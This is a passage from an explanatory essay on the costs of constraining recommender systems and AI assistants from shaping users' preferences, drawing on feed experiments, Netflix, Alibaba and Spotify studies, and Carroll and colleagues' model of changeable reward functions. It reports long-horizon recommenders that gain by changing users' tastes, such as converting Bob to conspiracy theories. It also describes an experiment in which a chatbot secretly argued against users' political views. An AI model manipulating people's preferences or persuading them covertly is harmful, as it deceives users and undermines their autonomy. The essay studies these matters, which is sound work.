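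The paper's subtitle claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Stafford objects in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. He speculates that X differed because its feed was already so infuriating that the alternatives were a respite. The team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, does not explain the pattern. Stafford's idea fits four of the five alternatives, which appeared to increase time on X. But the feed of posts with appeal to both parties significantly reduced it, so calmer political content does not always increase use.

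Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody can take for granted that a platform's existing ranking already maximizes engagement. People who expect every constraint to reduce engagement usually make this assumption, which is why the increase on X matters. A platform that has missed some way of holding people's attention could adopt a constraint and gain use, at least until it or a rival finds the better unconstrained ranking.

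The experiment could change feeds only on computers, though most social media use happens on phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and those who stayed may have been unusually tolerant of slow or altered feeds.

### How a loss can shrink or reverse

Companies have long known that a change's immediate effect can differ from its lasting one. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied how people respond to ads on Google's search pages. Showing fewer ads costs money immediately because people have fewer to click on. But people gradually learn to ignore ads if they see many poor ones, and to look at them if they see good ones. To measure this learning, the researchers showed two groups different ads for a long period, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups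 clicked came from what they had learned. Google later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

Facebook found a similar pattern with notifications. In 2022 its analysts described a long test in which some users received only a few notifications. These users visited less at first, but the loss faded over the following months and eventually became a gain. They were also more satisfied. Neither company was trying to protect its users' preferences, but both cases show that people can take months to respond to a product that bothers them less.

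A more recent experiment shows that the recommender can also respond to an intervention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that ran for about a week in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video apps. The app asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a small bonus to these clips' scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once one of the clips appeared in the user's feed.

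Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the bonus with 100,000 who were not. During the campaign, eligible users spent 14.75% *more* time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall. Their total use remained about 0.8 to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, and their late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

According to the researchers, the ranking model had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed them any, so it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The bonus led the model to show these users celebrity videos, and it learned from their positive response. After the campaign, it recommended more celebrity videos, along with more games, anime and sports, which often appear in the feeds of people who like celebrity content. It recommended fewer videos about books, cars and current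 affairs.

Users who never opened the app late at night showed no change in use, which is a useful check on the experiment. The size of the effect is harder to accept. Only 18% of eligible users received a clip, compared with 2% of the others. If the clips caused the whole difference, people who saw one because of the campaign nearly doubled their late-night use. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects look unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

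The app's owners lost nothing, but the campaign failed at its stated purpose because people stayed up later. It is therefore weak evidence that restraint is profitable, and better evidence of a problem with constraints that change what users see but not the training objective. The ranking model can learn from how people behave under the constraint and find another way to produce the same engagement. This would reduce the company's loss, but it could also undo the protection.

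### Why a two-week test can get the sign wrong

Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, so a two-week A/B test will usually end before they have finished.

Suppose a constraint immediately reduces the time each user spends by 5%. It also makes the product less tiresome, so that 3% of users leave each month instead of 4%. After two weeks, the constrained version has kept 98.5% of its users and the unconstrained version 98%. Total time is still about 4.5% lower with the constraint, so the company would probably reject the constraint. But total time is equal in the two versions after about five months. After a year, the constrained version has 13% more remaining users and is getting 7.6% more total time.

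A short test can also underestimate how much engagement a constraint loses, especially when the constraint limits preference shift. In the earlier news reader example, a constrained feed that shows only dry reports is still ahead of the sensational feed after two days, with 1.0 expected clicks against 0.9, but is well behind after ten. The sensational feed gets fewer clicks at first and more later, so a two-day test would miss the later gains.

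Which error is more likely depends on why people stay. The engagement lost to restraint will grow over time if the feed keeps people by cultivating tastes that only it satisfies well, and shrink if the feed wears them out. Kalra's experiment gives some reason to expect the loss to grow among the heaviest consumers of toxic posts, who were more likely to leave the app. When a user leaves in the second week of a test, the company loses two weeks of use by the end of the month, but many more by the end of the year.

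Testing a constraint on a small share of users may also give a poor estimate of its effect across a whole platform. If both groups share one ranking model, the model learns mostly from the larger, unconstrained group and may rank posts badly for the constrained one. The people who make posts also have little reason to change them for 1% of their audience. Stray and colleagues expect that if a whole platform favoured constructive posts, journalists and politicians would write more of them. The constrained feed could then have better posts to show than it would in a small test, but people could also learn to write posts that the classifier wrongly rates as constructive.

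### What time spent leaves out

A company could forecast long-run engagement perfectly and still not know how much its users had lost. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users about individual tweets, some from the platform's engagement-based ranking and others from a chronological feed. People tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading tweets from the engagement ranking, and they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. A company that replaced those tweets might lose clicks without taking away anything its users wanted.

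Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have strengthened echo chambers, because people also gave low ratings to posts from the other side. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 US users. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

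Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tried to measure users' losses in money by asking people in a survey experiment how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts again. People seemed to want more after a hateful post than after a neutral one on the same theme, though the evidence was only suggestive. Swearing made no clear difference to the amount, and people found the profane post more entertaining than its polite counterpart. A filter that hides both kinds of post as toxic may therefore benefit users when it removes hateful posts but make their feeds less entertaining when it removes profane ones, while engagement falls in both cases.

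Time spent can also rise while people like the product less. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative feeds raised time on X, but participants across the three platforms reported slightly worse experiences. They reported on whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection with others, or seen something that affected them badly. Most of the decline came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. The feed that favoured constructive posts and ranked toxic ones lower did not significantly worsen reported experiences, and it reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did.

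## Personalisation lost when data or planning is off limits

In most of the feed experiments, the ranking model kept its data about each user, and researchers or the company overrode some of its choices. Other constraints limit which user data a recommender may use or how far ahead it may plan. These limits can worsen even recommendations that nobody objected to.

A recommender predicts what a user wants now mostly from what the user did before. A rule against using personal data removes that history. A rule against modelling how users change also makes the predictions worse, though less obviously. Suppose an account shows 300 cartoons, watched over three years with a small child, and then fifteen baking shows in the past month. A recommender that allows for changing tastes will give the recent viewing more weight and suggest baking shows. One that must treat tastes as fixed will give all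 the viewing equal weight, and 95% of it is cartoons. That recommender can't plan to change the user's taste, but it also gets the present taste wrong.

### What Netflix would lose with cruder recommendations

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much viewing on Netflix depends on its recommender. Netflix employed or paid all of them. They fitted a model of viewers' choices to 35 days of data from early 2025, covering about 2 million US subscribers and 7,000 titles. In the model, each subscriber picks one title a day or watches nothing. The appeal of a title is

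appeal = (user's tastes that day) · (title's traits) + bonus if recommended + chance

The tastes and traits are lists of numbers that the model learns from what people watch, without labels for genre or cast. It works out a user's tastes from the sequence of titles they have already watched, so the tastes can change from day to day. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the homepage. If v is a title's appeal without the chance part, the probability that the user picks title j is

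P(j) = exp(vⱼ) / (1 + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + …)

where the 1 stands for watching nothing. Engagement here means the probability that the user watches anything at all that day.

Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably have watched them anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much viewing the recommendations cause. To measure this, the researchers relied on the randomness that the recommender uses to learn, which leads it to show different titles to similar users. They then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users, in which each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films or series. The model's predictions of where viewing went when a title became less prominent had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

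The researchers used the model to simulate three cruder recommenders. Concentration in this table is the sum of every title's squared share of viewing, which rises when a few titles account for most of the viewing.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
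| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

A ban on using personal data would leave roughly popularity ranking, which recovers only a quarter of what random recommendations lose. Matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used about ten years earlier, still personalises but describes each user by one fixed set of tastes. That makes it the closest of the three to a recommender that isn't allowed to model changes in taste. Its 4% loss also reflects a decade of other improvements, and the researchers used a basic, untuned version. However, they think the simulated losses are probably too small, because people who trust Netflix's recommendations now would rely on them less if they got worse.

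### Good targeting and mere exposure

A title gains viewers just by being on the homepage, whoever sees it. Zielnicki and colleagues wanted to know how much of the recommender's effect comes from this exposure and how much from showing each title to the right people.

Suppose a tenth of subscribers are keen on baking. On a given day, 10% of them would watch a certain baking show without a recommendation, and 25% would watch it with one. Among everyone else, the figures are 1% and 3%. The bonus from a recommendation is the same for both groups, roughly tripling the odds of watching, but it adds fifteen percentage points among the keen bakers and only two among the rest.

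If Netflix recommends the show only to the keen bakers, 25% of them watch it. An average subscriber without the recommendation would have a 1.9% chance of watching. The gap of 23.1 points has three parts:

- **Selection** accounts for 8.1 points, because the keen bakers were more likely to watch anyway (10% against 1.9%).
- **Exposure** accounts for 3.3 points, which is how much the recommendation would add for an average subscriber (from 1.9% to 5.2%).
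- **Targeting** accounts for the other 11.7 points, because the recommendation adds fifteen points for keen bakers instead of 3.3.

For a typical recommended title on Netflix, selection made up 51.3% of the gap, exposure 6.8% and targeting 41.9%. Exposure still matters, since recommending a title to an average user about triples the chance that they watch it, but targeting contributes about six times as much. Under matrix factorisation, the three parts were nearly equal. Without personal data, Netflix would therefore still benefit from showing people titles, but it would lose most of its ability to find the people whose viewing a recommendation would change. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. Hits appeal to almost everyone, and the most obscure titles may have too small an audience to find.

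### Two months without improvements

The losses above come from a model. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommendation algorithms in place at the start, and the other received every improvement as Netflix released it.

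The group with the improvements watched for 0.37% more hours, started 0.62% more plays and tried 1.2% more distinct titles. They also watched on 0.21% more days. The simulated 4% loss from matrix factorisation uses this last measure, so two months of progress closed about a twentieth of a ten-year gap. Aridor and colleagues compare the value of the whole gap to an improvement that Netflix valued at more than $1 billion in 2015. On that scale, a constraint that held the recommender back by two months would cost Netflix around $50 million, even though few subscribers would notice the change.

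The gains for subscribers are less clear. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the *share* of plays that lasted half an hour fell slightly, and so did the share that earned a thumbs-up. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to start some titles they were only mildly interested in. When they tried to allow for this, they could not tell whether the typical match had become better or worse.

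### A shop without personal data

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, tested a no-personal-data rule on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, they randomly split 555,800 customers into two groups. For one group, the homepage recommender could use each customer's demographic details and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other, it could use only data about products and merchants, so it recommended whatever was popular.

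*How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same experiment and followed customers from the homepage to the search bar, which worked as before for both groups. The last column here adds the averages for the homepage and search.

| Change without personal data | Homepage | Search | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | −84% | +6% | −40% |
| Orders | −86% | +7% | −9% |
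| Sales value | −81% | +6% | −5% |

The homepage recommendations became nearly useless for selling, but most customers who wanted something found it by searching. Search already brought in 87% of the sales value from the two channels, so a small percentage rise there made up for about half of the homepage's loss. The estimate of that rise is imprecise, and the true combined loss of sales value could be anywhere from zero to about 11%, though the fall in orders is more certain.

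Some sellers and customers lost much more than the platform did. CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works, reports that the number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their homepage sales, compared with 79% for leading sellers. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a university summary from USC Marshall, reports that browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer users and people in smaller cities and towns. Newer users have less practice at finding products in other ways.

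The rule also failed to stop the homepage from influencing what people looked for. Without personal data, the homepage showed 91% fewer clothes and more than four times as many groceries and furniture items, a category that includes pillows and tableware. Customers looked at 9% more clothes in search, and those looking for their usual kinds of product typed longer, more specific queries, presumably because they already knew what they wanted. Customers also looked at 26% more groceries and furniture in search. Even those who had shown little interest in these categories looked at more of them, and their queries were more often generic. The homepage may have reminded them of something they already needed, such as bin bags, or made them want something new, such as cushions.

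### Why the shop's figures look so much worse

The 81% loss at Alibaba and the 12% loss at Netflix measure different things. The 81% covers sales through one part of the shop, while the 12% covers all viewing on Netflix, including titles that people find by searching. The 12% also leaves out any damage to the row where people continue what they were already watching, which the simulation did not change. It is fairer to compare the 12% with Alibaba's combined figures, a loss of 9% of orders or 5% of sales value.

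Alibaba also had a much larger catalogue than Netflix, with about two billion product listings compared with about 7,000 titles. Someone choosing a film may be happy with any of several popular ones, but someone who needs shoes has no use for a popular pillow, so a shop's homepage is much worse without personalisation. However, the shopper can search for shoes, whereas someone choosing a film often doesn't know what to search for. A shop can therefore lose almost all the value of its recommendations and still keep most of its sales.

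An assistant is more like the search bar, because each conversation begins with a request. A rule against stored personal data should therefore worsen its answers less than it worsens a feed's recommendations, at least when the request contains the relevant facts. The rule would worsen answers more for requests like "plan my meals for next week", where a good answer depends on what the user ate and disliked before.

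Alibaba's figures come from a single day. Customers who find the homepage useless every day might stop opening the app, which would increase the loss. But Alibaba only removed data from its existing system. Given time, it could reduce the loss by redesigning the homepage, for example to ask people what they are shopping for.

### What a myopic recommender cannot do

A myopic recommender can use unlimited personal data and may predict the next click as well as any other system, but it cannot accept a worse response today to get a better one later. It would stop playing jazz to the funk listener after the first record that sounded shapeless to them. Its objective would also give it little reason to show an unfamiliar kind of video just to learn whether the user likes it, although the answer could improve its recommendations for years.

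*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) points out that a system trained with a horizon shorter than N steps cannot carry out a plan that needs N steps. This applies both to teaching someone a difficult concept and to manipulating their preferences, so a company that shortens the horizon to prevent the manipulation also prevents the teaching.

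In one of their examples, which resembles the earlier one about the news reader and sensational stories, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw some. A system that plans at least three steps ahead gains by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the original set. If the changed person would yield a higher average reward than the system could ever get without changing them, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them.

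Clickbait gives the opposite result. Suppose a user who trusts a video feed has a 50% chance of clicking on an honestly titled video and a 60% chance of clicking on clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the user becomes disillusioned and the chances fall to 20% and 30%. A myopic recommender shows clickbait every day, because clickbait always has the higher chance of a click that day. Over ten days it can expect 0.6 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.3 clicks. A recommender that plans for all ten days shows honest videos for the first nine and clickbait on the last, when losing the user's trust can no longer reduce its clicks. It can expect 9 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 5.1 clicks.

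Here the company loses about a third of its clicks under the myopic rule, and the user also gets a worse feed. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test in which YouTube replaced a score for immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement over the following days. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a later system, in full use on YouTube, that aims at long-term satisfaction and accounts for the chance that a user abandons the page. A company that now relies on such a system would give up more under a myopic rule than it would have in 2018, when its recommender was myopic anyway.

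The clickbait user is disappointed and clicks less, so a system that plans over a longer horizon can learn to avoid disappointing people. Bob, however, clicks more than ever after he is harmed. A longer horizon therefore protects users from harms that drive them away, but it also rewards the recommender for changing them in ways that make them stay.

### Whether a constraint has to give up the data

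All these figures overstate the loss from many limits on influence, because a company can stop shaping people's preferences and still use what it knows about them. A penalty on preference shift needs personal data, since the system has to estimate what each user wants now and how that would have changed without the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues describe one such objective, in which the system satisfies users as well as it can at each moment, but only in ways that let their preferences develop as they would have under an inaction policy. Such a recommender could still suggest baking shows to the former cartoon watcher, but it could not use its forecasts to plan how to give them a new taste.

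So the losses from popularity ranking at Netflix and from Alibaba's experiment are a poor guide to the losses from a penalty on preference shift. They apply to rules that withhold the data, including laws that let users choose feeds without profiling. A penalty can still cause a large loss. In the 2022 simulation of preference shifts, it cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, even though that recommender did not have to estimate its users' tastes.

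Maintaining a penalty would also reduce engagement. To estimate natural shifts from random recommendations, as that simulation did, a company would have to give some real users a random feed. If Netflix did this for 1% of its subscribers, the simulated 16% loss for each of them would reduce its total engagement by 0.16%. On Kalra's short-video app, where random posts cut time spent by 35%, giving 1% of users a random feed would reduce total time spent by 0.35%. These losses are small, though 0.16% is most of what Netflix gained from two months of work on its recommender.

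The objection is weaker if outsiders have to check that a company is complying. An auditor can check whether a ranking model receives viewing histories, but would find it much harder to verify that a model with full access to them never uses them to steer anyone. This is especially hard when the same calculation tracks both a user's present taste and its changes, as in the Netflix choice model. Regulators might therefore prefer the cruder rule of withholding the histories, even though it sacrifices more personalisation, and then the larger losses would be the relevant ones.

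### Personalisation can also narrow what people choose

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" on the app's home screen. One group saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country, while the other saw podcasts chosen by a model that used each person's music listening.

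People with the personalised row played 28.9% more podcasts than people shown popular picks, so switching from personalised to popular picks would cut podcast plays by about 22%. That loss would be for one new product, not for Spotify as a whole. Nearly all the extra plays came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast.

Holtz and colleagues measured variety by how evenly a person's plays were spread over Spotify's thirteen podcast categories. Among people who played at least one podcast, variety was 11.5% lower with the personalised row. Part of that gap could come from the extra listeners personalisation drew in, who may have been less adventurous. But the estimated fall was nearly as large among people who would have listened in either case. Listeners also became 6% more different from one another.

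Personalisation also seemed to affect the rest of the app, where people played 10.5% more podcasts and chose slightly less varied ones. The researchers take this as a sign that recommendations can change what people look for on their own. But the row disappeared once someone had played or followed a podcast, which could explain part of the effect, since a listener who liked the first episode may have had to find the second one elsewhere in the app.

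The Netflix studies measured concentration across the whole audience, so they only appear to contradict this finding. Popularity ranking would make viewing 42.5% more concentrated, and the two months of improvements made it 1.2% less concentrated. If Netflix recommends the same hit thriller, comedy and documentary to everyone, each person's viewing can be varied while the audience's viewing is concentrated on three titles. If it personalises, one person may get three thrillers and another three documentaries. Spotify's listeners also became more different from one another under personalisation, so the two companies' results agree on this point.

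The Netflix studies provide less evidence about the variety of each person's viewing. In the 60-day experiment, the number of distinct titles per subscriber rose faster than plays, which suggests that people were trying more things. But three unfamiliar thrillers would count as three distinct titles, and as only one category under Spotify's measure.

A rule that weakens personalisation could therefore broaden what each person sees while taking audiences away from everything except the hits. Makers of moderately popular shows would lose out, as Alibaba's smaller sellers did. The platform might recover some of its loss over time. Holtz and colleagues cite observational research on Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety itself makes people stay, short tests overstate how much the platform loses by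 personalising less, but people with varied tastes may simply be keener listeners.

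## Beneficial influence that a constraint also forbids

A strict influence constraint would forbid even the changes that users welcome, such as the funk listener's new love of jazz. Influence is beneficial when it changes users in ways they would endorse on reflection, such as by teaching them a skill or correcting a false belief. People rarely miss a taste they never acquired, so users may not notice when a constraint prevents such changes. The loss is also hard to see in any company's data.

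### A model in which the user can change

Engineers usually train AI systems against one fixed reward function, which scores whatever the system does. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues replaced it with a family of reward functions, one for each condition the user's mind might be in. They write θ for that condition. It covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user judges the system's actions. When the world is in state s and the system takes action a, both the world and the user may change:

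(s, θ) → (s′, θ′) with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Any version of the user can score this step, including one who does not exist at the time. A child and the adult they become may score the same piano lesson very differently, and the model has no rule for deciding whose score counts.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, a hypothetical system that does nothing. A system influences a user if it changes the probabilities of the sequences of mental states the user would pass through under that policy. The definition covers good and bad changes, whether intended or accidental. For example, a tutor influences a pupil by curing a fear of fractions, and a feed influences a user by keeping them from outgrowing a bad habit.

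What a constraint forbids also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for a feed that must show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treated showing honest news as doing nothing, and they acknowledge that this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

Bob, the user from the earlier example about conspiracy theories, has these scores for a single step:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
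|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

One exposure makes Bob a believer, and one step without exposure changes him back. Suppose the system runs for ten steps, and the Bob who exists at each step scores it. Leaving him alone scores 100 in total. Constant exposure scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. But the original Bob would score those ten steps of exposure at −1,000 and the believer would score them at 1,000, so no policy is best for both.

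If the original Bob minds exposure so much, he could score it far below −100, so that later gains could never make up for it. Carroll and colleagues argue that the believer could then raise his own scores in the same way, and each would keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out. While tired, she does not want the nudge. Once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so a formula based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. It cannot forbid the conspiracy feed while permitting the trainer's nudge. They decline to say whether nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

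The other main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant could talk him into becoming one, but he would then come to hate the life and score it at −10 for every step he remained a poet.

### Whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob and Diana, who always get the same treatment, and for Derek. At the start, the system has not yet acted on any of the three.

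| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at that step | Influence | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Influence | Influence |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Natural-shift reward | The user as they would have been without the system | Leave alone | Influence |
| No-influence constraint | The user at that step, with all influence forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone |
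| Myopic reward | The user at that step, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the user could become | Leave alone | Leave alone |

A long-horizon recommender that maximises total clicks is roughly maximising real-time reward. The usual way of training assistants on human ratings resembles maximising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has changed their minds, their ratings reflect that change.

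Natural-shift reward is close to one of the two references in the 2022 penalty experiment, which used random recommendations in place of inaction. At each step it averages the scores of the people the user might have become without the system, weighted by how likely each one was:

total = Σ over steps of Σ over θ of P(θ at that step | inaction) · R_θ(step)

This protects Bob, who would have gone on disliking conspiracy theories, but it fails Derek. Without the assistant, Derek would still long to be a poet, so the objective scores his life by that desire even though the actual Derek is miserable. The objective allows the system to influence users, but removes the reward for gaining their approval by changing what they want.

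The no-influence constraint does forbid it. The system maximises real-time reward, but only by policies that satisfy

P(sequence of θ | system) = P(sequence of θ | inaction)

Because the constraint is an equality, the system may not make any change in the user even slightly more or less likely. One exposure turns Bob into a believer, one workout changes Diana's view of nudges, and the assistant's encouragement changes Derek, so in each case the constraint permits only inaction.

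Unambiguous desirability is meant to be more permissive. A policy passes if every version of the user scores it at least as highly as inaction:

total score from θ under the system ≥ total score from θ under inaction, for every θ the user could reach

Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that cannot be improved for any version of the user without making it worse for another. Inaction always passes, because it is as good as itself. It is the only policy that passes for Bob, because the original Bob scores ten steps of inaction at 100, the most he can get, and vetoes every alternative. A single exposure would lower his total to −10. Tired Diana also vetoes every alternative to inaction.

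The test allows some influence, though not always a desirable kind. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so this policy passes. But Charlie's score for his own situation falls from −1 to −5, because he is now worried and is missing a higher target.

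These examples exaggerate how often a constraint would leave a system idle. Bob, Diana and Derek each face a system with only two possible actions, one of which is the influence itself. A general assistant has thousands of other possible actions. The no-influence constraint would still allow many of these, such as booking a train ticket, which doesn't change what most people want.

### The tutor and the therapy chatbot

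Carroll and colleagues name educational assistants and therapy chatbots as products whose main value may be in changing users for the better.

Under the no-influence constraint, an AI tutor could check the answers of a pupil who is afraid of fractions, but it could not make the pupil braver or more interested. If θ includes beliefs, the tutor might not even be able to teach the pupil why fractions matter, because a pupil who knows this will judge the lessons differently.

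A designer could exempt beliefs from the constraint, as Kanwal and Tran's separate rules for beliefs and preferences would allow. The system might then earn higher scores by misleading people, so Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring its actions as a correctly informed user would. With the exemption, the tutor could teach the facts, but it still wouldn't be allowed to change the pupil's fear.

A pupil who would rather do anything than practise scores every exercise below being left alone, so unambiguous desirability forbids the lessons even if the same pupil would be grateful for them in a month. The problem is worse for therapy, which often requires people to do what they currently most want to avoid. Someone who is afraid to leave the house may score a walk to the corner shop as low as tired Diana scores a workout.

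Optimizing for a user's initial preferences can harm the user. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, although he would have come to question them later. Natural-shift reward would avoid this if he was going to recover on his own, but if he was going to get worse, it would reward the chatbot for satisfying the preferences he would have when he was sicker.

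For such products, the alignment tax of a strict constraint is nearly the product's whole value. A penalty is less restrictive because a large enough benefit can outweigh it, but someone still has to set its strength and decide which scores count as the benefit.

### How much a conversation can improve what people believe

The best measurements of beneficial influence by an assistant concern false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, which would take a believer from 80 to 64 on the study's 100-point scale. The effect persisted two months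 later, and belief in other conspiracy theories also fell. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

The paper has since needed correction. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected files. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

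Other studies point the same way:

- *Just the facts* varied features of the conversations across eight versions, with 1,297 participants, and the effect survived most of the changes.
- *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The effect was 0.38 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.
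- A November 2026 review, cited by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, pooled nine trials of conspiracy dialogues and put the average at 0.45 standard deviations. An effect that large would move an average person past about two-thirds of an untreated group.

A rule against all influence would forbid these conversations, but a rule against shaping preferences could allow them, because here the AI only informs its users. So the strongest evidence that AI influence does good comes from influence that a carefully written constraint need not forbid. There is no comparable evidence of how much good a system does when it shapes tastes or motivation.

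Users could also get some of the same benefits elsewhere. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in which talking to an AI increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones as much as searching the web did. If an assistant refused to discuss politics, a curious user could search the web instead and might lose little. Search is a weaker substitute for people who are sure of a conspiracy theory, since they have less reason to look for the case against it.

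### Nudges and donations

A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a default option, that leaves every alternative open. An assistant could deliver many of them each day, as Diana's trainer does. How much good this would do depends on how well nudges work, which was disputed in 2022. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish successful trials and ignore failures, and estimated 0.04.

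An effect of 0.43 would take an average person past about 67% of those who received no nudge. An effect of 0.04 would take that person past 52%, hardly more than the 50% expected if nudges did nothing. A ban on nudging by assistants could deprive people of a good deal of help with saving, exercise and diet if Mertens and colleagues are right, but the average user would lose almost nothing if Maier and colleagues are right. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even though the average one does not. A firm would lose most by giving up those nudges, and the average effect is little help in identifying them.

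Influence can also benefit people other than the user. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

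That money is a clear gain for the charity. It is harder to say whether the AI's influence was beneficial for the donors, since they left 21 pence poorer and nobody asked whether they would endorse this on reflection. The researchers offered people a new donation decision about four and a half months later and could detect no remaining effect on their generosity.

The AI's effect on political opinions also faded. In the other experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI had shifted people's views on policy by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale immediately after the conversation, but by only 1.9 points five to ten months later. Estimates based on surveys taken right after a conversation will therefore overstate both the lasting good that users lose under a constraint and the lasting harm they avoid.

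### Would a ban on hidden influence be cheap?

A milder rule would forbid only influence that the system conceals. The experiment by Velez and colleagues seems to show that this rule would prevent very little beneficial influence. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

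The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have swung the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is so imprecise that the true effect on votes could be zero.

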